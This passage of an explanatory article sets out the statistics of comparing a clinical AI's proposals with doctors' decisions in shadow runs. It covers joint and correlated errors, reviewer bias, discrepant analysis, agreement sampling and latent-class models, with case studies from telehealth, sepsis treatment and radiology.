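If the AI and the doctors disagree in 6.8% of cases, and the doctors are wrong in 5%, the AI's error rate is somewhere between 1.8% and 11.8%. The organiser needs a good estimate of the doctors' error rate to get even this wide range. Without one, the organiser can conclude only that at least one of the two, the AI or the doctors, is wrong in at least 3.4% of cases. Perfect agreement doesn't establish the AI's error rate on its own either. If the doctors are wrong in 5% of cases and the AI always agrees with them, the AI is also wrong in 5%.

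Organisers can narrow the range only by learning something about j, for instance from an agreement sample. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) illustrates how much shared error can vary even when each checker's accuracy is fixed. When one checker is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in up to 5% if they are not.

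### When both choices are reasonable

In practice, many disagreements will be acceptable variation, unlike the ones discussed so far, which all contained an error. For example, the AI might propose amoxicillin where the doctor prescribed doxycycline, for a patient who can take either.

In the independent example, the AI and the doctor are both right in 9,310 of the 10,000 cases. If they choose different but reasonable actions in 10% of those, the comparison flags another 931. There are now 1,611 disagreements, and 190 of them are still AI errors, so their share drops from 28% to about 12%. Human errors make up 30%, and in the remaining 58% nobody made a mistake.

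Variation of this kind can easily affect the reviewers more than the quality of the AI does. Doubling the AI's error rate to 4% would add 180 disagreements to the original 680, while acceptable variation adds 931. A good list of equivalent treatments could remove most of those 931 before anyone reads them.

Acceptable variation also weakens the estimate of a. The AI and the doctor can disagree without either being wrong, so D − h is no longer a lower limit for the AI's error rate. The upper limit of D + h still holds, because each AI error is either a disagreement or an error that the doctor also made. With 1,611 disagreements, though, that limit is 21.1%, which is too high to be reassuring about an AI whose true error rate is 2%.

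### More than two options

A doctor choosing a diagnosis has thousands of options, so two wrong answers can differ, and the comparison misses only the joint errors in which both made the same mistake. If s is the rate of those identical errors, the formulas become:

D = a + h − j − s

share of AI errors flagged = (a − s) ÷ a

When there are only two options, s equals j and these are the earlier formulas again.

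How often two wrong answers match depends on the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

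Suppose the 60% figure applied to the run with 100 joint errors. The AI and the doctor would make the same mistake in 60 cases and different ones in 40, so there would be 540 disagreements instead of 500. The AI would be wrong in 140 of them, and the comparison would miss 30% of the AI's errors instead of 50%. The doctor would be wrong in 440. The two counts add up to more than 540 because both are wrong in 40 cases.

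That figure comes from pairs of models, and a person and a model probably match less often. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,133 written cases. When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to have put the same wrong diagnosis first. A shadow run on open-ended diagnosis should therefore miss fewer joint errors than one on a yes-or-no question, though it will usually also turn up more acceptable variation.

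Researchers can overlook this difference when they measure how similar two sets of mistakes are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that one popular measure counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. That measure would rate two models that were always wrong as perfectly alike, even if they never gave the same answer.

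### Why the same cases catch both

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but usually optimistic. Decades ago, some engineers of safety-critical software relied on this assumption when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping to catch faults by comparing the outputs. The Airbus A310 controlled its flaps with two such programs and a system that disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

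*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and checked the results against a version they trusted. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

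But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one Virginia program failed. If their wrong outputs had also matched, comparing those two programs would have revealed none of the Virginia program's failures.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They caution that the result comes from one small program and may not extend to others.

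Hard cases can produce extra joint errors even if nothing else connects the AI and the human. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard. The AI gets 11% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones wrong, and the doctors get 32% and 2% wrong. The overall error rates are still 2% and 5%. Errors are independent within each group, but there are about 37 joint errors instead of 10, because the AI and the doctors both make more than half of their mistakes on the same 1,000 patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a mammogram study with a similar pattern, in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

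Joint errors can also come from information missing from the file, like the letter about the allergy, or from training on doctors' past decisions. Amoei and colleagues warn that a language model trained largely on medical writing may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. They also caution against reading too much into the resemblance, since doctors and language models can both fix on a first impression but may do so with different patients.

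Difficulty seems to explain the smaller part of why language models make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about each pair, and this explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Some pairs may be hard for models but not for people, so 7% could be too low. Even so, the models' similar training probably matters a great deal.

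### How much human and AI errors overlap

Researchers often report overlap as a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and approaches 1 as both sides go wrong on exactly the same cases. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula that converts it into joint errors:

j = ah + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × h(1 − h))

The first term, the product ah, is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. In the 10,000-case example it comes to 10 cases. The square root is about 3.05%, so a correlation of 0.3 adds a little over 90 more. Even that correlation is enough to produce the second column of the table, where the comparison misses half of the AI's errors.

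Measured correlations between people and models are in that region. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of whether people and AI can recognise synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between human raters and each of four models across 999 images, and of 0.66 to 0.84 between the models themselves. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. An organisation that replaced the human in a shadow run with a second language model would save money but would probably miss more errors.

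Choosing a second model from a different company may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues tested how often pairs drawn from 15 models both accepted the same false claim. With one of their methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate rose slightly. Those models made many errors, so about half of their shared mistakes were due to chance. When errors are rarer, chance explains a smaller share of them. In the 10,000-case example, it accounts for only 10 of the 100 joint errors, so a lower correlation would reduce the total substantially.

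A hospital should not use any of these correlations directly in its calculation. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people and models often get wrong, and their raters were not specialists. The physicians studied by Zöller and colleagues are a closer match. They listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases where a given model had missed it. Their errors clearly overlapped with the models', though the cases came from a teaching platform and may have been unusually hard. According to Amoei and colleagues, nobody has published such a breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

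The overlap also grows if the human sees the AI's output. In one part of the study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw Sonnet's three best candidates before choosing an answer. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions could have contributed.

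### A grave error in one case in 10,000

An error rate of 2% gives every mistake the same weight, but an overseer may fear one particular mistake most. For example, an AI that proposes a fatal overdose in one case in 10,000 would propose 100 a year if it later handled a million cases a year.

A shadow run of 10,000 cases would contain one such proposal on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of at least one requires about 30,000 cases. If reviewers read every disagreement in 10,000 cases and find no overdose that only the AI proposed, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. Even if the run contains one, it is only one of the 1,611 disagreements.

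Joint errors make an AI's errors take longer to show up as disagreements. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, calculated the size of this delay for "comparison testing" of software, in which engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ. Let r be the share of a fault's failures in which the other program fails identically. In the worst case, the expected number of tests before the fault shows up is 1 ÷ (1 − r) times what it would be if engineers could recognise every failure. For an AI and a human, r is s ÷ a, calculated for a single kind of error.

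| Share of the fault's failures that the other side repeats (r) | How many times longer the search takes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 100% | The fault never shows up |

If doctors would have prescribed the same overdose in half of the cases where the AI proposes it, the run needs about 60,000 cases instead of 30,000.

The comparison can miss 90% of the failures from a fault with a single cause and still reveal it eventually, because the fault needs to show up only once for engineers to find it and fix it everywhere. Researchers who examined the faults from the 1986 experiment found very few pairs that always failed identically. Far more often, two faults caused failures together on some inputs and separately on others. Similarly, an AI that ignores scanned letters will sooner or later be compared with a doctor who has read one. But somebody has to investigate every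 disagreement and recognise the fault, and many of a language model's errors may have no single cause to fix.

### What happens as the AI improves

If the doctors' error rate stays at 5% while the AI improves, disagreements will continue, but a growing share of them will come from the doctors' mistakes. The next table again assumes 10,000 cases and independent errors. Its counts are averages, so some include half a case. The last column adds acceptable variation in 10% of the cases where the doctors and the AI are both right.

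| AI error rate | Disagreements | AI errors among them | AI's share | AI's share with acceptable variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% | 42% |
| 5% | 950 | 475 | 50% | 26% |
| 2% | 680 | 190 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 545 | 47.5 | 9% | 3% |

When the AI's error rate is 10%, about two of every three disagreements are AI errors. At 0.5%, reviewers have to read between 11 and 12 disagreements to find one AI error, or about 31 if there is acceptable variation. At that rate, the disagreements are very useful for auditing the doctors, since 91% of them are human errors when there is no acceptable variation.

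The disagreement rate becomes a poor guide to progress. When the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, it makes a quarter as many mistakes, but disagreements fall only from 680 to 545. Anyone who treated the doctors' decisions as correct would conclude that the AI was wrong in 5.45% of cases, about eleven times the true 0.5%.

Something like this happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers once used to compare their models. It scores a model with tests that come from human programmers' work, though it isn't a shadow run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them. Often the tests required details that a correct solution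 didn't need. Such flaws would have mattered little when models were failing most of the problems, but by early 2026 the best models were solving about 80%, and flawed problems made up a large part of the rest.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) gives a smaller example. Researchers rechecked cases where a model's answer differed from the human annotators' label. They found that the annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 supposed errors by OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of 31 by GPT-4o. The paper acknowledges that the annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

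Joint errors may become more important too. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It is less clear whether better models' mistakes also become more like doctors' mistakes, but Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can improve on average while its remaining errors shift towards the cases that clinicians get wrong. Knight and Leveson offer a possible reason, which is that ordinary testing may catch unusual faults first and leave those that reflect common misunderstandings.

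A shadow run could do the same to an AI. Suppose the developers use the results of the run with 100 joint errors to correct all 100 errors that only the AI made. The AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1%. In the next 10,000 similar cases, the AI and the doctor disagree 400 times, and the doctor is wrong every time. The AI is still wrong in 100 cases, but the comparison flags none of them.

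## Judging who was right

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers could always tell whether the AI or the doctor was wrong. Reviewers get some verdicts wrong, and their mistakes can badly distort the record of the AI's errors. In the run with 680 disagreements, the AI was wrong in 190 and the doctors in 490. A reviewer who gets 10% of verdicts wrong will blame the doctors for 19 of the AI's errors and the AI for 49 of the doctors'. The reviewer will then attribute 220 errors to the AI, more than a fifth of which were the doctors'. The problem grows as the AI improves, because the doctors' errors then outnumber the AI's by more.

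### Reviewing one disagreement

A careful reviewer starts with the file as it stood when the doctor made the decision, and writes down what they would have done before seeing what the doctor did or what the AI proposed. This prevents either action from swaying the reviewer's first judgement, as the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice swayed the physicians in Pakistan. Leaving out later entries also guards against hindsight. A reviewer who knows that the patient came back with a rash will find the penicillin allergy much easier to spot than the doctor did.

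The reviewer then sees both actions, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which was the AI's. Somebody first has to put them into the same format, because a reviewer could easily tell a doctor's "amox 500" from an AI's two polite sentences of explanation.

The reviewer judges the AI's action and the person's action separately, marking each as acceptable, wrong or impossible to judge. Asking which was better would be quicker, but the reviewer would then have to mark one action as wrong even when both were acceptable. The earlier example with acceptable variation included 931 disagreements in which both choices were reasonable. If the reviewer had to choose between them and favored each side equally often, about 465 of the AI's reasonable choices would count as errors, more than twice its 190 real errors. A forced choice also hides cases where both actions were wrong, because the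 less harmful one counts as right.

Reviewers need the verdict "cannot tell" because the file may lack the fact that explains the decision. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews studies comparing AI with the hospital boards that plan cancer treatment. In several of them, the boards overruled the AI's guideline-based advice for good reasons that its input did not include, such as earlier side effects or the patient's wishes. A reviewer reading the same incomplete file would probably side with the AI. Organisers can therefore ask the treating doctor for an explanation after the reviewer has recorded a blind verdict. They should keep both the blind verdict and any revised one, because a doctor who learns of a disagreement may give a reason that played no part in the original decision.

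Two reviewers should judge each case separately, and a third should decide the cases where they differ. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. In the run with 680 disagreements, reviewers would then wrongly blame the AI for about 14 of the doctors' errors instead of 49. This takes roughly 1,480 reviews instead of 680: two for each case, plus about 122 by the third reviewer. Reviewers who trained in the same department probably share some habits, so the real improvement will be smaller.

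When there are only a few possible actions, experts can judge all of them before anyone has chosen. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, had five sepsis experts rate every treatment option for six difficult written cases. The experts finished before the study recruited any of its 228 physicians, so the physicians' choices could not influence the ratings. Without AI advice, the physicians collectively chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options, and picked one that the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. Because the choices varied so much, a single reviewer's preference would have been a poor standard for judging them.

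### Physicians recheck a benchmark

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, followed much of this procedure to check MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions AI developers use to test whether language models can work out medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from written notes. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and a script to calculate the official answers. The check was therefore not a shadow run, because it compared one AI-assisted answer with another, but reviewers of a shadow run could use the same method.

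The researchers had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer 1,047 questions without seeing the official answers. They ran it five times on each question and generally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. That gave them 887 new answers. In 286 cases, the new answer differed from the official one by more than 5%, or Gemini classified the question as having no answer.

They then ranked the cases by the size of the disagreement and gave 50 from the ranked list to three physicians, matching each case to a physician who knew that kind of score. In most cases, the physician saw neither answer and computed the score from scratch. The physicians could consult guidelines, and they could answer "N/A" if the note did not support a score. This option mattered because a substantial share of the disagreements came from notes that omitted or only implied something the calculation needed. Other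 questions made no medical sense, such as one about applying a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

The physicians' answers matched Gemini's in 37 of the 50 cases and the official ones in 10. In at least three cases they matched neither, so a reviewer choosing only between the two would have had to endorse a wrong answer. Only one physician reviewed each case, so the study did not measure how often two physicians would agree, and the researchers acknowledge that physicians also make calculation errors. The 50 cases were among the largest disagreements, where one side has often made a gross mistake, so Gemini might not match physicians 74% of the time when the disagreements are smaller.

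### Language models as first reviewers

Three physicians could check 50 cases, but checking all 1,047 would have been impractical, so Ye and colleagues used language models for the first round. Before the recomputation, they had Gemini audit the official answers. Gemini was given each answer and the creators' derivation, and it could search the web for the scoring rules. In 279 cases (26.6%), it marked the answer wrong in at least four of five attempts. A physician checked seven of these cases and agreed with Gemini every time. However, the physician had picked the seven cases and read Gemini's criticism, so this was a weaker test than the blind review of the 50.

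The audit estimated that 26.6% of the answers were bad, and the recomputation estimated 27.3%. The same model did both, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent checks would be. Running a model five times averages out its random errors, but a model that misapplies a scoring rule will probably do so all five times, as the researchers point out. Adding other models helps only somewhat, because the nine in Kohli's panel made many of the same mistakes.

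A language model may also favour AI-written answers because they resemble what it would have written. As the final judge of the 50 cases, Gemini would have rejected every official answer, including the 10 that matched the physicians'. A shadow run could have the same problem if the reviewing model were closely related to the AI under test. Whenever the two shared a misconception, the reviewer would mark the AI right and the doctor wrong.

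Shared misconceptions can also inflate an AI's score. Ye and colleagues report that leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised answers than against the official ones. Much of that difference probably reflects errors in the official answers, given how often the physicians sided with Gemini. But most of the revised answers came from Gemini, so a model that makes some of the same mistakes would get credit for them.

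Organisers can reduce the bias by giving the reviewing model only the actions, such as the drug and dose, and by choosing a model from a different developer. They still need to measure the remaining bias by having blinded clinicians review a random sample of the model's verdicts, then counting its mistakes separately in each direction. If the model wrongly clears the AI in 12 cases out of 100 and wrongly clears the doctor in three, it favours the AI, but its overall accuracy of 85% would not show this.

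### Why outcomes do not settle the matter

The patient's outcome can't replace this review, because she received only the doctor's treatment. If she recovers on amoxicillin, she might have recovered just as quickly on doxycycline, and if she gets worse, she might have done even worse on doxycycline. A later test can settle some facts, such as whether she had an infection at all, but it can't show what the other drug would have done.

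*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records which doses of fluids and vasopressors to recommend. The researchers compared its recommendations with the doses doctors actually gave in 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI would have chosen, and it rose as the actual dose moved away from the AI's in either direction. A reader could easily conclude from this that the doctors were usually wrong when they disagreed with the AI.

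The main objection had appeared five months earlier, in a paper that shared three authors with the AI Clinician study. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar system on sepsis records and got the same kind of curve. They then drew the curve for two absurd policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three looked the same.

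This happens because sicker patients receive higher doses and are also more likely to die. Suppose an AI never recommends a vasopressor. The least ill patients, who received none, match its advice exactly, and perhaps 10% of them die. The most ill patients, who received the largest doses, are furthest from its advice, and perhaps 40% of them die. Withholding the drug then looks like the best policy, even if the drug saved many of the people who received it. The random policy gave a similar curve because most of the doses it could choose were tiny compared with the largest ones, so its advice was usually close to no treatment.

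This means the curve could look much the same whether the AI Clinician's doses were good or bad. Researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was, but only as far as the records capture it. Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistical check can confirm that the records contain every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

The AI Clinician study also used a more formal method called importance sampling. It estimates how patients would fare under the AI by giving more weight to those whose real treatment resembled the AI's advice and little or none to the rest. This can leave very few patients to base the estimate on. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 out of 3,855 patients had received the AI's recommended treatment throughout, and their stays were much shorter than usual. In one version, the best-scoring policy was never to treat anyone, because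 the only patients who still counted were those well enough to need no treatment.

After other critics raised similar problems, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their AI did not benefit from this bias towards healthy patients. On average it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave, whereas an AI that benefited from the bias would mostly have recommended no treatment. But they accepted that where the AI and the clinicians differ, "little inference can be drawn", whichever was right. Those are the cases that a shadow run sends for review. They also wrote that the system was far from ready for use on patients.

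An average over all patients can also hide poor performance on the hardest ones. Sivaraman and colleagues used importance sampling to test a more recent sepsis AI on 6,928 patients, and estimated that it did better than the original clinicians. The advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organs and among those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely. In the six difficult written cases, the experts rated the AI's recommendation optimal 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the unaided physicians. Six cases are too few to rank the AI against physicians in general. But disagreements in a shadow run probably include many difficult cases, so a good overall average is weak evidence that the AI was right when it disagreed with people.

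### The bias from reviewing only disagreements

Judging only the disagreements would give a misleading error rate, even if every verdict were correct. Laboratories have long known this problem from discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, retest only the samples on which the two differ, and correct the old results accordingly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients, in which a definitive test reveals each patient's true condition.

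| | Patients | New test wrong | Old test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests agree | 211 | 7 | 7 |
| The tests disagree | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 220 | 8 | 15 |

A laboratory retests only the nine disagreements and finds that the new test was right in eight. If it corrects the old results in those eight cases and assumes that the 211 agreements are right, agreement between the new test and the corrected results rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test really made eight mistakes, but only one is counted, because the old test made the same mistake in the other seven cases. The new test missed 7 of the 51 people who had the condition, but according to the corrected results it missed 1 of 46.

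The nine retests correctly show that the old test made seven more errors than the new one. The old test made less than twice as many errors, but the retests make it look eight times as error-prone. The correction also can't lower the agreement rate, because it only turns disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would raise the agreement rate.

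Some laboratories still report results this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 discrepant results from a test for brain infections and then reported better agreement on positive samples, though 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated discrepancies but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance, which avoids the bias.

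In a shadow run, the bias makes the AI look safer than it is. In the example with 100 joint errors, reviewers who judged all 500 disagreements perfectly would find 100 AI errors and report an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 2%.

Ye and colleagues make a similar assumption when they extend their results to the whole benchmark, treating the official answers as correct in all 761 cases that the recomputation did not flag. This favours the official answers in the comparison with Gemini's, as they intend, but it does not count mistakes that both share. The 761 also include 160 cases in which Gemini's five attempts did not agree well enough to give an answer, and the researchers suspect that these were especially hard.

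### The agreement sample

An agreement sample can correct the bias from reviewing only disagreements. The FDA describes a design in which investigators apply the definitive test to every disagreement and to a random sample of agreements. A shadow run can do the same, but the organisers must weight the result, because each sampled case stands for many that nobody read:

estimated AI errors = AI errors among the disagreements + (errors in the sample ÷ sample size) × number of agreements

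The run with 100 joint errors has 9,500 agreements, so a random sample of 300 agreements would contain about three of those errors. That is a rate of 1%, or 95 errors among the 9,500. Adding the 100 errors from the disagreements gives 195, close to the true total of 200. Without the weighting, the organisers would count only 103. The estimate is still rough, because three errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 275 joint errors in the whole run.

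Often the sample will contain no errors. In the run with independent errors, only 10 of the 9,320 agreements are joint errors, and a sample of 300 has about a 72% chance of missing all of them. The organisers can't conclude from a clean sample that the agreements contain no errors, but they can use the "rule of three" to set an upper limit on the error rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is three divided by the sample size. The rule works because if the true rate were p, the chance of drawing n cases without an error would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

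For 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%, or about 93 hidden errors among the 9,320 agreements. Adding the 190 AI errors among the disagreements gives a total of up to 283, so the AI's error rate is between 1.9% and about 2.8%. The disagreement rate and the doctors' error rate alone gave a range of 1.8% to 11.8%. A clean sample of 1,000 would lower the limit to about 28 hidden errors.

A sample of this size would probably miss a single grave mistake. If the AI and the doctor chose the same fatal overdose in one of the 9,320 cases where they agreed, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including it.

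The weighting also multiplies the reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly condemn three sound decisions in the sample of 300, the estimate gains 93 errors that never happened. Agreements therefore need the same review process as disagreements, with two reviewers and a tie-break. Organisers should also mix the two kinds of case, because reviewers who know they are reading agreements may expect to find nothing wrong. Reviewers can make their own decision without knowing which kind of case they have, since they make it before seeing any other decision.

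A reviewer who shares the doctor's bad habits will approve the same mistakes. The FDA accepts such a study only if it judges answers by the best available method of establishing the truth, which a colleague's opinion often is not. Reviewers from another hospital, or extra lab tests for some of the sampled patients, could reveal errors that the whole department makes.

### Estimating errors without reviewers

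Statisticians have also tried to work out error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this for two imperfect tests used on the same people in two populations. The method is a latent-class model, in which each person's true condition is an unknown that the model has to infer.

In a shadow run, the "tests" could be the AI and the doctors, and the populations could be two clinics, one of which has far more patients who need antibiotics. Each clinic supplies three independent figures: how often both the AI and the doctor prescribe, how often only the AI does, and how often only the doctor does. The two clinics together supply six figures, which are enough to solve for six unknowns without anyone reviewing a case. Four of the unknowns are how often the AI and the doctors each miss a patient who needs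 antibiotics and how often each prescribes them needlessly. The other two are the shares of patients in each clinic who need antibiotics.

This works only if the AI and the doctors are each as accurate in one clinic as in the other. Their errors also have to be independent, both among patients who need antibiotics and among those who don't. Hard cases make their errors less independent. When the AI and the doctor both miss the same difficult infection, their agreement tends to count as evidence in the model that they were right, so both can look more accurate than they are. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that errors in medical tests often aren't independent either.

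A flawed latent-class estimate can still be better than treating the doctors as always right. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the results, but did much less harm than treating an imperfect test as the truth. Newer models allow for errors that occur together. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests some of these models on simulated data.

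But somebody still has to choose the model, and the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, notes that even with ten tests, it is usually hard to tell which form of dependence between them is correct. A shadow run normally has only two tests, the AI and the doctor. The article discusses the alternative of establishing the truth for some patients, which in a shadow run means sending an agreement sample to reviewers.

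## What reviewed clinical disagreements turned out to be

In 2024, researchers studied Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American clinic that treats patients by video. They had reviewers judge every disagreement between an AI and the clinic's doctors, along with a random sample of the cases where the two agreed. Before the call, the AI asks the patient about 25 questions in a chat and reads their medical record. It then proposes a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. The doctor talks to the patient and decides what to do.

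*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's proposal with the physician's final decision in 461 visits, most of them for respiratory or urinary symptoms. The AI and the physician counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and dose, the laboratory tests and any referral. They agreed in 262 visits (56.8%) and disagreed in the other 199.

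The physicians could see the AI's advice, so this was not a silent comparison. They had to scroll down to find it, and nobody knows how often they did. If any of them copied it, that would have raised the agreement rate.

Two experienced physicians spent about 20 minutes on each case and scored the AI's decision and the treating physician's separately. A third joined them when their scores were far apart, which happened in 114 of the 199 disagreements but only 2 of the 85 sampled agreements. The results below cover all 461 visits, with each sampled agreement weighted to represent about three agreements.

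| Score | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

In 111 of the disagreements, one side's decision was inadequate or potentially harmful and the other side's was better. The physician made the worse decision in 71 of these (about 36% of all the disagreements) and the AI in 40 (about 20%). In the remaining 88, the two decisions got the same score, or one was rated optimal and the other reasonable.

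The AI's decisions were inadequate or potentially harmful in about 64 of the 461 visits. The physician also did badly in about 25 of those 64, or roughly four in ten. If their errors had been independent, both would have done badly in about 13 visits.

Several facts about the study give reason to doubt that the AI made better decisions than the physicians. The adjudicators knew which decision was the AI's, because the formats differed. They worked from transcripts, so they could not see what the physician saw on the video. An "optimal" decision was one that followed clinical guidelines, and the developers had built guideline rules into the AI. K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees did the adjudicating. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its advice because its confidence was too low.

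The AI's lead also varied by type of symptom. For urinary symptoms, the AI's decision scored higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician's in 9.2%. The AI often scored higher because physicians treated repeated infections without ordering a urine test. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. Visits for urinary symptoms were about a fifth of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's overall lead.

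### Missed bleeding on brain scans

In radiology, researchers have often used an AI to look for human errors instead. They run it on scans that radiologists have already reported as normal and send the ones it flags to a reviewer. Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues did this at Yale with 5,585 head scans on which radiologists had reported no bleeding (*Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*, 2019). The AI flagged 28, and three brain-imaging specialists agreed that 16 of them (57%) showed a bleed. One of the patients came back six days later with a much larger bleed, according to HealthExec's *AI-powered peer review catches key findings missed by radiologists*.

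Rereading 28 scans uncovered 16 missed bleeds, which is an excellent result. But the Yale team did not run the AI on the other 980 scans, on which radiologists had not ruled out a bleed, so the study could not measure how many bleeds the AI would have missed. The study's 1.6% miss rate for the radiologists matches 16 misses out of 996 bleeds (16 plus 980) and assumes that the AI caught every miss.

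The Alfred Hospital in Melbourne repeated the exercise with less impressive results. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, collected 2,916 head scans, and their AI flagged 20 that radiologists had reported as clear. A single specialist reviewed the 20 and found that ten were false alarms, mostly caused by image artefacts, and one was unclear. The other nine showed blood, but in two of these another report already described it, and in three the blood was expected after surgery. The remaining four were real misses, though in two of them a later scan had shown that the bleed was gone.

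The confirmed share could therefore be 45% (nine scans with blood), 20% (four misses) or 10% (two misses that no later scan had followed up). Each is correct for a slightly different question, so organisers should choose the question before the review starts.

Afterwards, a specialist at the same hospital read all 1,446 new scans, including those on which the AI and the radiologist agreed, and found 30 bleeds that the AI had missed. The audit of flagged scans could not have found such errors.

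### Six chest conditions at one NHS trust

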